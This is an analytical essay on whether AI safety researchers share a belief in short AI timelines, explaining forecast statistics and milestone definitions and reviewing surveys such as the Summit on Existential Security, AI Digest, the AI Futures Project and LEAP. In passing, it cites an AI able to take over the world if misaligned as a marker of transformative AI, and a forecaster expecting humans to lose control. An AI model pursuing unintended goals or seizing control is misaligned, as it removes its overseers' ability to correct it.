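# Short AI timelines as a shared premise of AI safety debates

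## What AI timelines are and what it means for a field to share a premise

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its members work for AI companies, non-profit organisations, universities and governments, and they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, whether states should halt development, and which technical problems deserve the most effort. Many of these disagreements depend partly on people's beliefs about when dangerous systems will arrive, which are called "AI timelines". A plan that needs fifteen years may be a good one if those systems are thirty years away, but it is useless if they are three years away. Critics say that nearly everyone in the field assumes an early date and argues only about what follows from it. Defenders reply that the evidence points to an early date. Judging between them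 requires being clear about what a timeline is, because two people can name the same year and still disagree.

### Reading a timeline

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level. Let F(t) be the probability they assign to AI reaching that level by date t. F is close to zero today and rises with t. The median is the date when F reaches 0.5, and the 25th percentile is the date when it reaches 0.25. The 80 per cent interval runs from the date when F is 0.1 to the date when it is 0.9, leaving a 10 per cent chance that AI reaches the level earlier and a 10 per cent chance that it does so later or never. The mode is the single most likely year. When people quote one year as their timeline, they usually mean the median.

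Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, publishes his timeline distributions in unusual detail. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution for the arrival of an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance of such an AI arriving by then. Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term: 28 per cent before January 2029, 35 per cent in the next four years, 13 per cent in the four after that, and 24 per cent later. The cumulative probability is therefore 63 per cent by January 2033 and 76 per cent by January 2037, which puts the 75th percentile near the end of 2036.

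| Point on Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve | Date |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2027 |
| 25th percentile | 2028 |
| Mode (peak) | 2028 |
| Median | 2030 |
| 75th percentile | about the end of 2036 |
| 90th percentile | after 2050 |

The curve is lopsided, with its 10th percentile about three years before the median and its 90th more than twenty years after. Forecasters call this a long right tail. Most AI timelines have one because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could arrive arbitrarily late. People quote medians instead of averages because a few very late dates make an average much later. Anyone who gives "never" any chance has no finite average, but still has a median as long as that chance is below one half.

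Mixing up these statistics has caused confusion. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, posted in January 2026, lists newspapers that compared the old mode, 2027, with a new figure of a different kind and reported the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median, which was 2028 in April 2025, did later move to December 2030.

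In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the group's medians for expert-level AI back toward the present by about a year and a half. By late November, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and the forecaster Ege Erdil, Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50 per cent (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). The curve from the start of the year had put the chance of meeting a slightly lower standard by that date at about 28 per cent. Because these forecasts changed within a year, any quoted timeline should include the date it was made.

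Medians also hide where people differ. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the 10th percentiles all fell between January and June 2027. The medians ran from November 2027 to January 2030, and the 90th percentiles were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. So three colleagues who share a mathematical model nearly agree on how soon such an AI could arrive but differ by about forty years on how late it could be. Similarly, in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil described the three sets of timelines from an earlier discussion with Kokotajlo and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra as differing by factors of about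 three. Ord, who thinks everyone should hold a wide distribution, points out that those three curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal.

### The same year for different events

A timeline also needs a milestone, and the usual terms for milestones are vague. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a machine with the breadth of ability that humans have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the term has no firmer definition than that, and that three of the most cited recent definitions measure three different quantities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by language models and checked by its authors, takes AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range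 of domains. That is a lower bar than Kokotajlo's, which requires matching the top experts at nearly everything. Others set the bar lower still. Ord mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that the best existing systems already qualify.

Ord concludes that the word "AGI" was more useful when AGI was far off, not that it is now useless. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for being inside the cloud and for being above it, but as the mist thickens around them, they cannot say at which step they entered it.

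The large expert surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Its meaning has also changed, though it looks more exact. Two papers that appeared a month apart in 2017 defined it differently. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* defined it as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* kept an older definition from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required only that machines can do most professions at least as well as a typical human. Machines could easily reach these two thresholds decades apart. HLMI below always has the stricter meaning.

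Even under the strict definition, forecasts can depend on how the question is worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance by 2047. They asked other respondents when it would be feasible for machines to carry out every occupation, and that forecast reached an even chance only in 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two questions seem equivalent, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap of almost seventy years.

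Unlike the other terms, transformative AI is defined by its consequences rather than its abilities. It means AI that changes civilisation. Ord's markers are that it could take over the world if it were misaligned (that is, if it pursued goals its makers did not intend) and that it doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said he chose this threshold because people mostly want a timeline in order to know by when their work must have produced results, and this threshold is "the deadline for alignment". The markers are hard to observe, and people could argue for years over whether a given system could seize power. They also might not arrive together, since an AI could speed up science a great deal without having that ability. Transformative AI is still the best milestone for judging a field whose purpose is to be ready in time.

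Suppose two researchers both give 2035 as their timeline. One means the year a laboratory could build a system able to do most paid work, and the other means the year AI has doubled the pace of science. The second event would probably come later, because it takes time to build enough computing capacity to run many copies and for AI to learn particular jobs, a lag that Ord guesses could be anywhere from six months to twenty years depending on the job. So the second researcher probably expects the laboratory system well before 2035, and therefore has shorter timelines than the first.

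Unstated conditions cause similar problems. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues forecast HLMI assuming that science would continue without major disruption. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had never made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some authors had assumed they did not. Its dates are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects a treaty to delay AI by a decade could accept those dates and still plan for AI to arrive later.

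Sarma and colleagues conclude that people still disagree substantially when they use the same definition and have the same information, even if they have similar training and work in the same organisation.

### What "short" used to mean

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also changed. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, traced the change in an April 2025 essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with "short timelines" argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within ten or twenty years, and that preparation should start at once because it might take decades. People with "long timelines" saw no sign that such systems would arrive in the next thirty years and thought the work premature. Toner recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the claim that advanced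 AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036.

A "short" timeline now commonly means two to five years. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. Many people described as having long timelines now say ten to twenty years, which people with short timelines used to say. Toner is describing people who argue about advanced AI, and scientists more broadly may not have changed their views in the same way.

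This makes it risky to compare statements from different years. A researcher who said "my timelines are long" in 2018 and says so again in 2026 may have halved the estimate in between. From here on, therefore, the words have fixed meanings, whatever a given author intended by them:

- The short-timelines premise is the belief that transformative AI is at least as likely as not within twenty years.
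- Very short timelines have a median within about five years.
- Long timelines have a median more than twenty years away.

Under the twenty-year cutoff, even Erdil, Ord's example of a forecaster with long timelines, accepts the short-timelines premise. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045 at the time, and Patel gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. Ord, whose own median for transformative AI is 2038, also accepts the premise, as does Kokotajlo. The premise is broad, so finding that most safety researchers hold it would not show that they agree on anything as definite as "before 2030".

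The twenty-year line is also arbitrary, and the wording of a question can be enough to move a group across it. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and their answers put an even chance 17 years away. The other half gave the probability for a given year, and their answers put an even chance 34 years away. So any finding that depends on which side of twenty years a group falls should be read alongside the wording of the question.

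### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that AI safety "shares the premise" of short timelines can mean that nearly everyone in the field believes timelines are short, that the field's arguments depend on short timelines, or that the field ignores people who reject them. Critics and defenders both tend to conflate these meanings, but any of them could be true without the others.

Surveys are the most direct evidence of what the field believes. They need to cover safety researchers in particular, specify the milestone, and collect probabilities as well as a year. They also need a comparison group, because a belief that most machine learning researchers also hold is not specific to safety researchers. Selection effects can distort the results, since people's existing beliefs can affect whether they enter a group or answer a survey. A questionnaire about AI timelines probably appeals most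 to people who think the subject is urgent.

People in a field can share a belief without their arguments depending on it. They might all expect transformative AI by 2040 but work on problems that would matter just as much if it arrived in 2070. We can test this by substituting a later date in each dispute and checking whether the positions still make sense. Some will, because they need only a weaker premise. The old case for early preparation, as Toner describes it, required a real chance of advanced AI within twenty years, which someone with a median of 2070 can accept. The discussion between Kokotajlo and Erdil shows both patterns. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent and Erdil puts it at about 20, but they agree that the world needs a serious plan, and a 20 per cent chance is enough to justify one. They disagree about slowing down. Kokotajlo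 expects humans to lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, and this disagreement depends largely on their timelines.

Whether dissenters get a hearing is harder to establish. Relevant evidence would include who receives grants and jobs, whose arguments others cite and answer, and what people with long timelines say about how colleagues treat them. A scarcity of dissenters is weak evidence of exclusion. Some may have left because of hostility, but others may have changed their minds or never joined, since someone who expects no dangerous AI for fifty years has little reason to make a career of AI safety. A researcher whose case for a later date draws detailed replies has had a hearing, even if the case persuades nobody.

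All of this is compatible with the premise being true. Nearly all geologists accept plate tectonics and base their arguments on it, and someone who denied it would reasonably struggle to get a paper published. Short timelines have much less support than plate tectonics, but recent events have not counted against them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had expected slower progress over the previous eighteen months than occurred. Even if the premise is true, how the field came to agree on it remains an open question. If only people who already expected AI soon joined the field, its members would agree just as much even if AI were another century away.

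## Surveys of AI safety researchers

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers from which to draw a random sample. Surveyors have instead questioned people they could reach, such as guests at an event or subscribers to a newsletter. Readers can learn little from the forecast dates these surveys collected unless they know who was invited to answer and who did.

### The Summit on Existential Security

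The most senior sample comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering run by the Centre for Effective Altruism for people who lead work on existential risks (threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many AI safety researchers came to the subject through it. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers asked attendees for the year by which they saw a 50 per cent chance of AGI and, optionally, the year for a 25 per cent chance. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers.

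The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts as automatable once people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not any employer buys them. Since the 2025 economy includes builders, barbers and waiters, the definition requires capable robots as well as software.

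| | 50 per cent chance of AGI (59 answers) | 25 per cent chance of AGI (48 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 2033 | 2030 |
| Mean answer | 2034 | 2030 |
| Middle half of answers | 2031 to 2036 | 2028 to 2031 |
| Full range | 2027 to 2045 | 2026 to 2040 |

Of the 59 respondents, 22 per cent gave at least even odds of AGI by 2030 and 73 per cent by 2035. Every respondent's median fell within twenty years of February 2026, so none held long timelines, but the field's leaders did not agree that AGI would arrive before 2030.

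The short-timelines premise is about transformative AI, but the organisers asked about automating jobs, which is not exactly the same thing. Many respondents would probably expect transformative AI first, because automating physical jobs also requires robots. One wrote that their answer would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. Someone who thinks civilisation will change only well after job-automating AI exists would put transformative AI later. Even if ten years were added to every answer, 73 per cent of the medians would still fall within twenty years.

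The attendees agreed much less about danger. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ran from 5 to 95 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50. People with earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means that differences in dates account for about 6 per cent of the variation in risk. (The organisers also asked where money and effort should go, and there the answers did divide partly by timeline.)

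The middle half of the answers, 2031 to 2036, shows how much the 59 respondents' best guesses for AGI's arrival differ, not how uncertain the group is about the date. All 59 could answer 2033 while each thinks the true date might be 2028 or 2100. One commenter on the published results confused the two, arguing that the organisers had understated how much opinion varies and citing Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast for superintelligence, which had a 10th percentile of 2027 and a 90th of 2195. Another, posting as Buck, replied that this range reflects one person's uncertainty, whereas the organisers had reported many people's medians.

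The organisers asked attendees only for the years by which they gave AGI a 25 per cent and a 50 per cent chance of arriving. If attendees resemble Kokotajlo and his two colleagues, who differ mainly over how late advanced AI could come, these questions covered the part of the forecast where people agree most. An attendee with a median of 2034 and a 30 per cent chance of AGI after 2060 could have given the same answers as one who was sure of it by 2040.

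In their summary of the memos attendees wrote for the event, the organisers list timelines among the areas of active debate. They also describe broad agreement that being ready for several possible futures matters more than predicting which one will happen.

### Who was invited

A commenter named Jan objected that the organisers had chosen a group "heavily selected for belief alignment" with one cluster of opinion, which Jan called "EA/Constellation/Trajan House". Constellation is a shared research centre in Berkeley, and Trajan House is an Oxford building that has housed effective altruist organisations. Jan said the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with this cluster, gave them memos by some of its most central members, polled them, and presented the results as the views of leaders in AI safety. Jan guessed that the cluster accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of thinking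 about existential risk and AI safety.

Ollie Rodriguez, who ran the survey, accepted part of this criticism. Rodriguez wrote that an event about existential risk does select for such views and that some people answered after reading the memos and the agenda, but thought it likely, without having full data, that many had answered before reading either. The organisers picked out some memos at the start but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes, and some of the organisers' picks were less popular than others. Rodriguez's impression from running the survey was that views varied widely.

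Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought this reply missed Jan's point, since several other groups care about existential risk and do not belong to the cluster Jan described. Ngo named five:

- the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence would probably be fatal
- the Pause AI campaign
- academic machine learning researchers
- people who study the social and political side of AI safety, or systems of many interacting agents, among whom Ngo counted both Jan and himself
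- people around Anthropic, who tend to look more kindly on racing to build AI

An attendee answered that about two and a half of the five groups had "decent" representation. Ngo suggested a harder test, whether the organisers invite each group's strongest critics of the consensus, and expected the summit to do moderately well on it. Ngo was more worried about the averaging, because the published figures give equal weight to the few people at a gathering that size who shape the field's thinking and the many who do not.

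Not all of these objections bear on the dates. The memos Jan complained of urged more attention to people using AI to seize power. Reading them could easily change someone's view of where money should go, but they offered no obvious reason to move a forecast for AGI from 2045 to 2033. Including the missing groups could have shifted the result either way. More academics would probably have made the forecast later, while more people from Anthropic might well have made it earlier, since the company's head has predicted something like AGI by 2030 at the latest.

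A commenter called titotal raised a selection effect that skews survey results toward shorter timelines, because people who expect AGI very late are less likely to become leaders in AI safety. People who worry about the harms of present-day AI and doubt that AGI is near often call themselves AI ethicists, and they are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

If the 59 were a random draw from the whole field, finding no long timelines among them would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 5 per cent of the field holds them. But suppose that one researcher in five has long timelines and that such people are a tenth as likely as others to attend the summit. They would then make up about 2.4 per cent of attendees, and a sample of 59 would contain none of them nearly one time in four. The result is therefore good evidence about the sort of people who go to the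 summit, but it cannot rule out a sizeable minority with long timelines elsewhere in the field.

The answers also date from February 2026. Kokotajlo's group has shortened its forecasts since then, and some attendees have probably done the same.

### The AI Digest forecasters

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to a general audience, had a larger and more open sample. Around the start of 2025, 421 people took part by forecasting the coming year in AI. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, reports that most of them came through AI Digest's posts on X and its monthly newsletter. They included well-known figures such as Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, but the typical participant was junior. Of all participants, 73 per cent had some professional or academic experience of AI, and about 15 per cent, or some sixty people, had more than five years of it.

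Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030, and 90 per cent expected it by 2040. Three quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Epoch AI considers this mix of views fairly common in the AI safety community, and says the participants are probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world. Participants did not have to work on safety, so the sample is best understood as people interested enough in the subject to spend an evening on forecasting questions about it.

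These juniors seem to have had shorter timelines than the summit's leaders, but the gap may only reflect how they understood the milestone. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, while 22 per cent of the summit respondents expected AGI by then, even though HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task and the summit's AGI only at nine roles in ten. Epoch AI gives this strict definition of HLMI and adds that it seems to include robotics. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which announced the next round of the exercise, instead describes the same milestone as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. If participants had the cognitive version in mind, the summit's forecast needs adjusting before the two are compared. The respondent quoted earlier would have taken off at most three years for computer jobs alone, and subtracting three years from the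 summit's median of 2033 gives 2030, the same as AI Digest's median.

The two samples also differ in their later forecasts. About a tenth of AI Digest's participants, some forty people, expected HLMI after 2040, while three quarters of the summit's attendees gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2036. The open call therefore drew more people at both extremes than the invitations did. Still, at most a tenth of its participants could have held long timelines, but AI Digest recruited from its own readership, where the same selection effect applies.

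The 2026 round closed on 25 January. The organisers asked about benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up the people who use it. Every question was optional, so any timelines will come from the participants who chose to give them.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasters

A few safety researchers publish forecasts under their own names and explain their reasoning. In the best documented forecasts, from August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, and their medians span about two years. These are three people's opinions, not a survey, but they show the reasoning behind such a date.

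The core of the August forecast is a simple extrapolation. Let U be the factor by which AI currently speeds up coding at the leading companies, so that U = 2 means the work goes twice as fast. The forecasters assume that the gain, U − 1, grows exponentially, doubling every d months, and that the Automated Coder arrives when U reaches a threshold U*. The wait is then

d × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)] months.

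Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The gain (the speed-up minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so it would reach the threshold in the spring of 2028. In the group's full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more of the work, so the date is earlier.

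The present speed-up is hard to measure. The evaluation organisation METR measured speed-ups of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thinks these figures are too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 4 in April 2026, though they have reasons to overestimate. Yet a 75-fold difference in the starting gain (0.04 against 3) changes the formula's forecast by less than three years. A speed-up of 4 in August 2026 gives an Automated Coder in about September 2027, and a speed-up of 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest possible value, gives one in spring 2030.

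The doubling time matters much more, as does the assumption that growth stays exponential. If the doubling time were ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's 21 months would become 42. Anthropic's surveys of its staff imply a doubling time of about two months, or three and a half after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both sense that growth is slower. Someone who doubts that a trend measured over seven months will hold for two more years can reject the result without disputing any other number in the calculation.

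Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that two other ways of anchoring the model, one using company revenue and the other using the length of the tasks AI can complete, gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had set the inputs, because Kokotajlo guessed the parameters for all three. The group admits that its members may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed what they already believed.

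The other two adjusted the model's output using their own judgement. Lifland moved the date later to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60 and 80 per cent.

The group's members still disagree despite working together. In August, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts was less than two and a half years away, and that the gap between his median and Lifland's had not narrowed. Lifland replied that this was somewhat concerning. The group is mixed evidence on whether the field suffers from groupthink. Its members share a model and borrow one another's estimates, so their forecasts are not fully independent, but they continue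 to disagree publicly about the result.

### Other safety researchers

Most people who do safety work neither attend summits nor publish forecasts, and the evidence about their views is older and more limited. In 2024, the technology company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, the researchers generally did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly believed that their colleagues did.

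This result is now old, and it does not count against the short-timelines premise, since someone who expects AGI in eight or fifteen years also answers "not within five". But it shows how a field can seem more uniform than it is. If researchers privately expect AGI in the mid-2030s and each assumes that the rest expect it by 2029, they may plan and argue as though everyone held the earlier date. AE Studio raised a related concern in the opposite direction, suggesting that if most researchers think they have more than five years, it might be worth funding some work on a faster schedule. At the summit two years later, most of the leaders also did not have a median within five years, even if outsiders or junior colleagues suppose otherwise.

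Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and reports many of the answers separately for academics, industry staff and safety researchers. The "timelines" in the paper are desired ones, and none of the answers reported by group is a forecast. Field asked when people should build AGI, with options from never to as fast as possible, and safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". A person can hold that preference whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2080.

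Two other questions address this more directly. Respondents rated their agreement with a list of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
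| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The gaps are large and in the direction that critics of the field would predict. However, neither row shows when respondents expect AGI. Someone who expects it in 2070 could firmly reject the statement about distance because they think fifty years is barely enough time to prepare. The statement about existing paradigms is better evidence about timelines, since a person who thinks current methods are enough has one less reason to expect a long wait. Safety researchers leaned towards agreeing with that statement, and the others leaned towards disagreeing.

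The gaps between safety researchers and academics in Field's survey probably rest on the answers of only seven safety researchers. Safety researchers made up 9.3 per cent of the sample, and their average scores all match a whole number divided by 7 (1.86 is 13 divided by 7, and 3.57 is 25 divided by 7). Most of them came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the study. About one in ten of the 1,090 people whom Field emailed responded, and Field acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to do so. Results from so few people, mostly from one programme, can suggest a difference between safety researchers and academics but cannot establish its size.

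More recent surveys of opinion in the field have focused on other questions. For example, CaML, a research group, ran *Community polls on alignment controversies II* to see where the field divides. It invited anyone interested to rate their agreement with disputed claims about alignment, and asked them to read claims about the future as covering roughly the next two years unless stated otherwise. Such a short horizon keeps the answers checkable, but it leaves little room for disagreements about later decades, such as the 2040s.

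The size of the consensus remains uncertain. Suppose, based on Jan's guess about the summit, that its cluster is 30 per cent of the field and that everyone in it accepts the short-timelines premise. A majority of the field would then accept the premise if only 29 per cent of everyone else did, and the share among AI Digest's participants was well above that. The claim that nearly everyone accepts it is harder to support. If "nearly everyone" means 90 per cent, 86 per cent of the people outside the cluster would have to agree. The surveys described here give a fair idea of the spread of dates among prominent safety researchers and the keenest followers of AI forecasting. They provide much less information about the engineers, academics and government evaluators who do safety work without belonging to either group, and who would have to make up most of that 86 per cent.

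## Surveys of machine learning researchers and other forecasters

Expecting AGI in the early 2030s sets safety researchers apart from machine learning researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments), who mostly give dates around the middle of the century or later. US national security professionals and the users of a forecasting website, however, give dates close to those of the leaders at the Summit on Existential Security.

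### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best recent comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose organisers have questioned a standing panel about AI roughly every month since the summer of 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they started it because accounts of AI's future clashed and hardly anyone had systematically recorded what experts and the public believed. The participants in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 58 superforecasters and 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. More than half of the experts were therefore economists or policy researchers, so LEAP is not a survey of machine learning researchers.

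The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports, the organisers asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. They then asked in which year this would happen, supposing it did. AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

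- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80 per cent. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, and their median date was 2047.

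Anyone who quotes 2050 as the experts' timeline drops the condition attached to it. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 puts the condition back.

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25 per cent | about 20 per cent |
| 2050 | 50 per cent | about 40 per cent |
| 2065 | 75 per cent | about 60 per cent |

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, midway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' overall median is about 2057. Linear interpolation between the published points gives about a one in three chance by the spring of 2046, twenty years after the survey.

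These calculations are only approximate, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80, 50 and 90 per cent, and the chance that it arrives by 2039, if it comes at all, at 10, 25 and 60 per cent. The medians are 80 and 25 per cent, which multiply to 20 per cent. But the panellists' overall chances of AGI by 2039 are 8, 12.5 and 54 per cent, with a median of 12.5 per cent. The product of the medians is too high in this example, but with other answers it could be too low.

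Another difficulty is that the question concerns what panellists will agree on, and they could be slow or wrong. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, describes a problem that such wording caused in an earlier wave. The organisers had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would pick each as the best match. The average answer for "rapid" was 23 per cent, which the institute's report presented as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But a share of votes is not a probability, since a panellist who is sure that progress will be slow, but expects a quarter of the others to call it rapid anyway, should answer 25 per cent.

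Even when forecasters are asked what the majority of the panel will decide, their answers depend on their beliefs about the panel as well as about AI. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance and thinks the panel would recognise it 90 per cent of the time, but would wrongly report it 20 per cent of the time if it had not happened. They should then put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36 per cent. The scenario description ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading what the organisers wanted.

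The institute corrected its report but defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, whereas anyone can check how the panel voted, so the organisers can score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a question about the panel's vote separates a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what informed colleagues will conclude. titotal agreed that some questions should be scorable, but wanted the organisers to ask directly about AI progress as well. That seems right, since most readers want the direct answer.

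In the eighth wave, panellists answer the AGI question with a probability, so their answers can't be confused with vote shares, but the answers still depend on the panel's judgement. A panellist who is certain that AGI will arrive by 2100, but sees a 20 per cent chance that the panel will fail to agree that it has, would answer 80 per cent. So would one who gives AGI a 75 per cent chance, trusts the panel to recognise it, and sees a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm if it never arrives. The dates would also be later if the panel needed several years to decide. Subtracting five years for this delay would still leave the experts' overall median in the early 2050s.

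Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, suspected a bias in the other direction. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard pointed out that even the "slow" scenario had household robots loading dishwashers by the end of 2030. Panellists who took that scenario as the minimum progress to expect may have given earlier dates than they otherwise would.

LEAP also asked about AI's impact, which is closer to the idea of transformative AI than its AGI question is, and the answers suggest somewhat earlier dates. Panellists assigned probabilities to the levels of forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society. Electricity, a "technology of the century", is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of being at Level 8 in 2040, 24 per cent at Level 9 and 11 per cent at Level 10. Superforecasters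 gave almost the same figures.

The experts see a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, but about a 20 per cent chance that most of the panel will have agreed by 2039 that AGI exists. Some of the difference may arise because the institute reports means for the impact question, and a few very high answers raise a mean more than a median. If an effect on the scale of electricity counts as transformative, the experts put the chance by 2040 at 70 per cent and clearly accept the short-timelines premise. But Ord's markers, a doubled pace of science and the ability to take over the world, fit Levels 9 and 10 better.

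The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded to the impact question in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average expected level of impact rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The main evidence on machine learning researchers as a group is older. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 2,778 published researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of machines being able to do every occupation by 2116. Grace and colleagues report that the HLMI date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. It then moved thirteen years earlier in a little over a year, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

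This survey represents its population much better than anything available for AI safety researchers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that its staff wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, paid those who took part, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15 per cent responded. Safety researchers were probably keener than others to answer, but only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so safety researchers made up at most roughly a tenth of the sample. There was also a bias in the opposite direction, because people who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and tended to expect HLMI sooner. A perfect sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

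The surveys' weakness is that answers changed enormously with the wording of the questions. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw figures respondents had entered, before any curve fitting.

| What machines can do | Median answer when asked for the wait until an even chance | Median answer when asked for the chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
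| Every task (HLMI) | 20 years | 30 per cent |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2 per cent |

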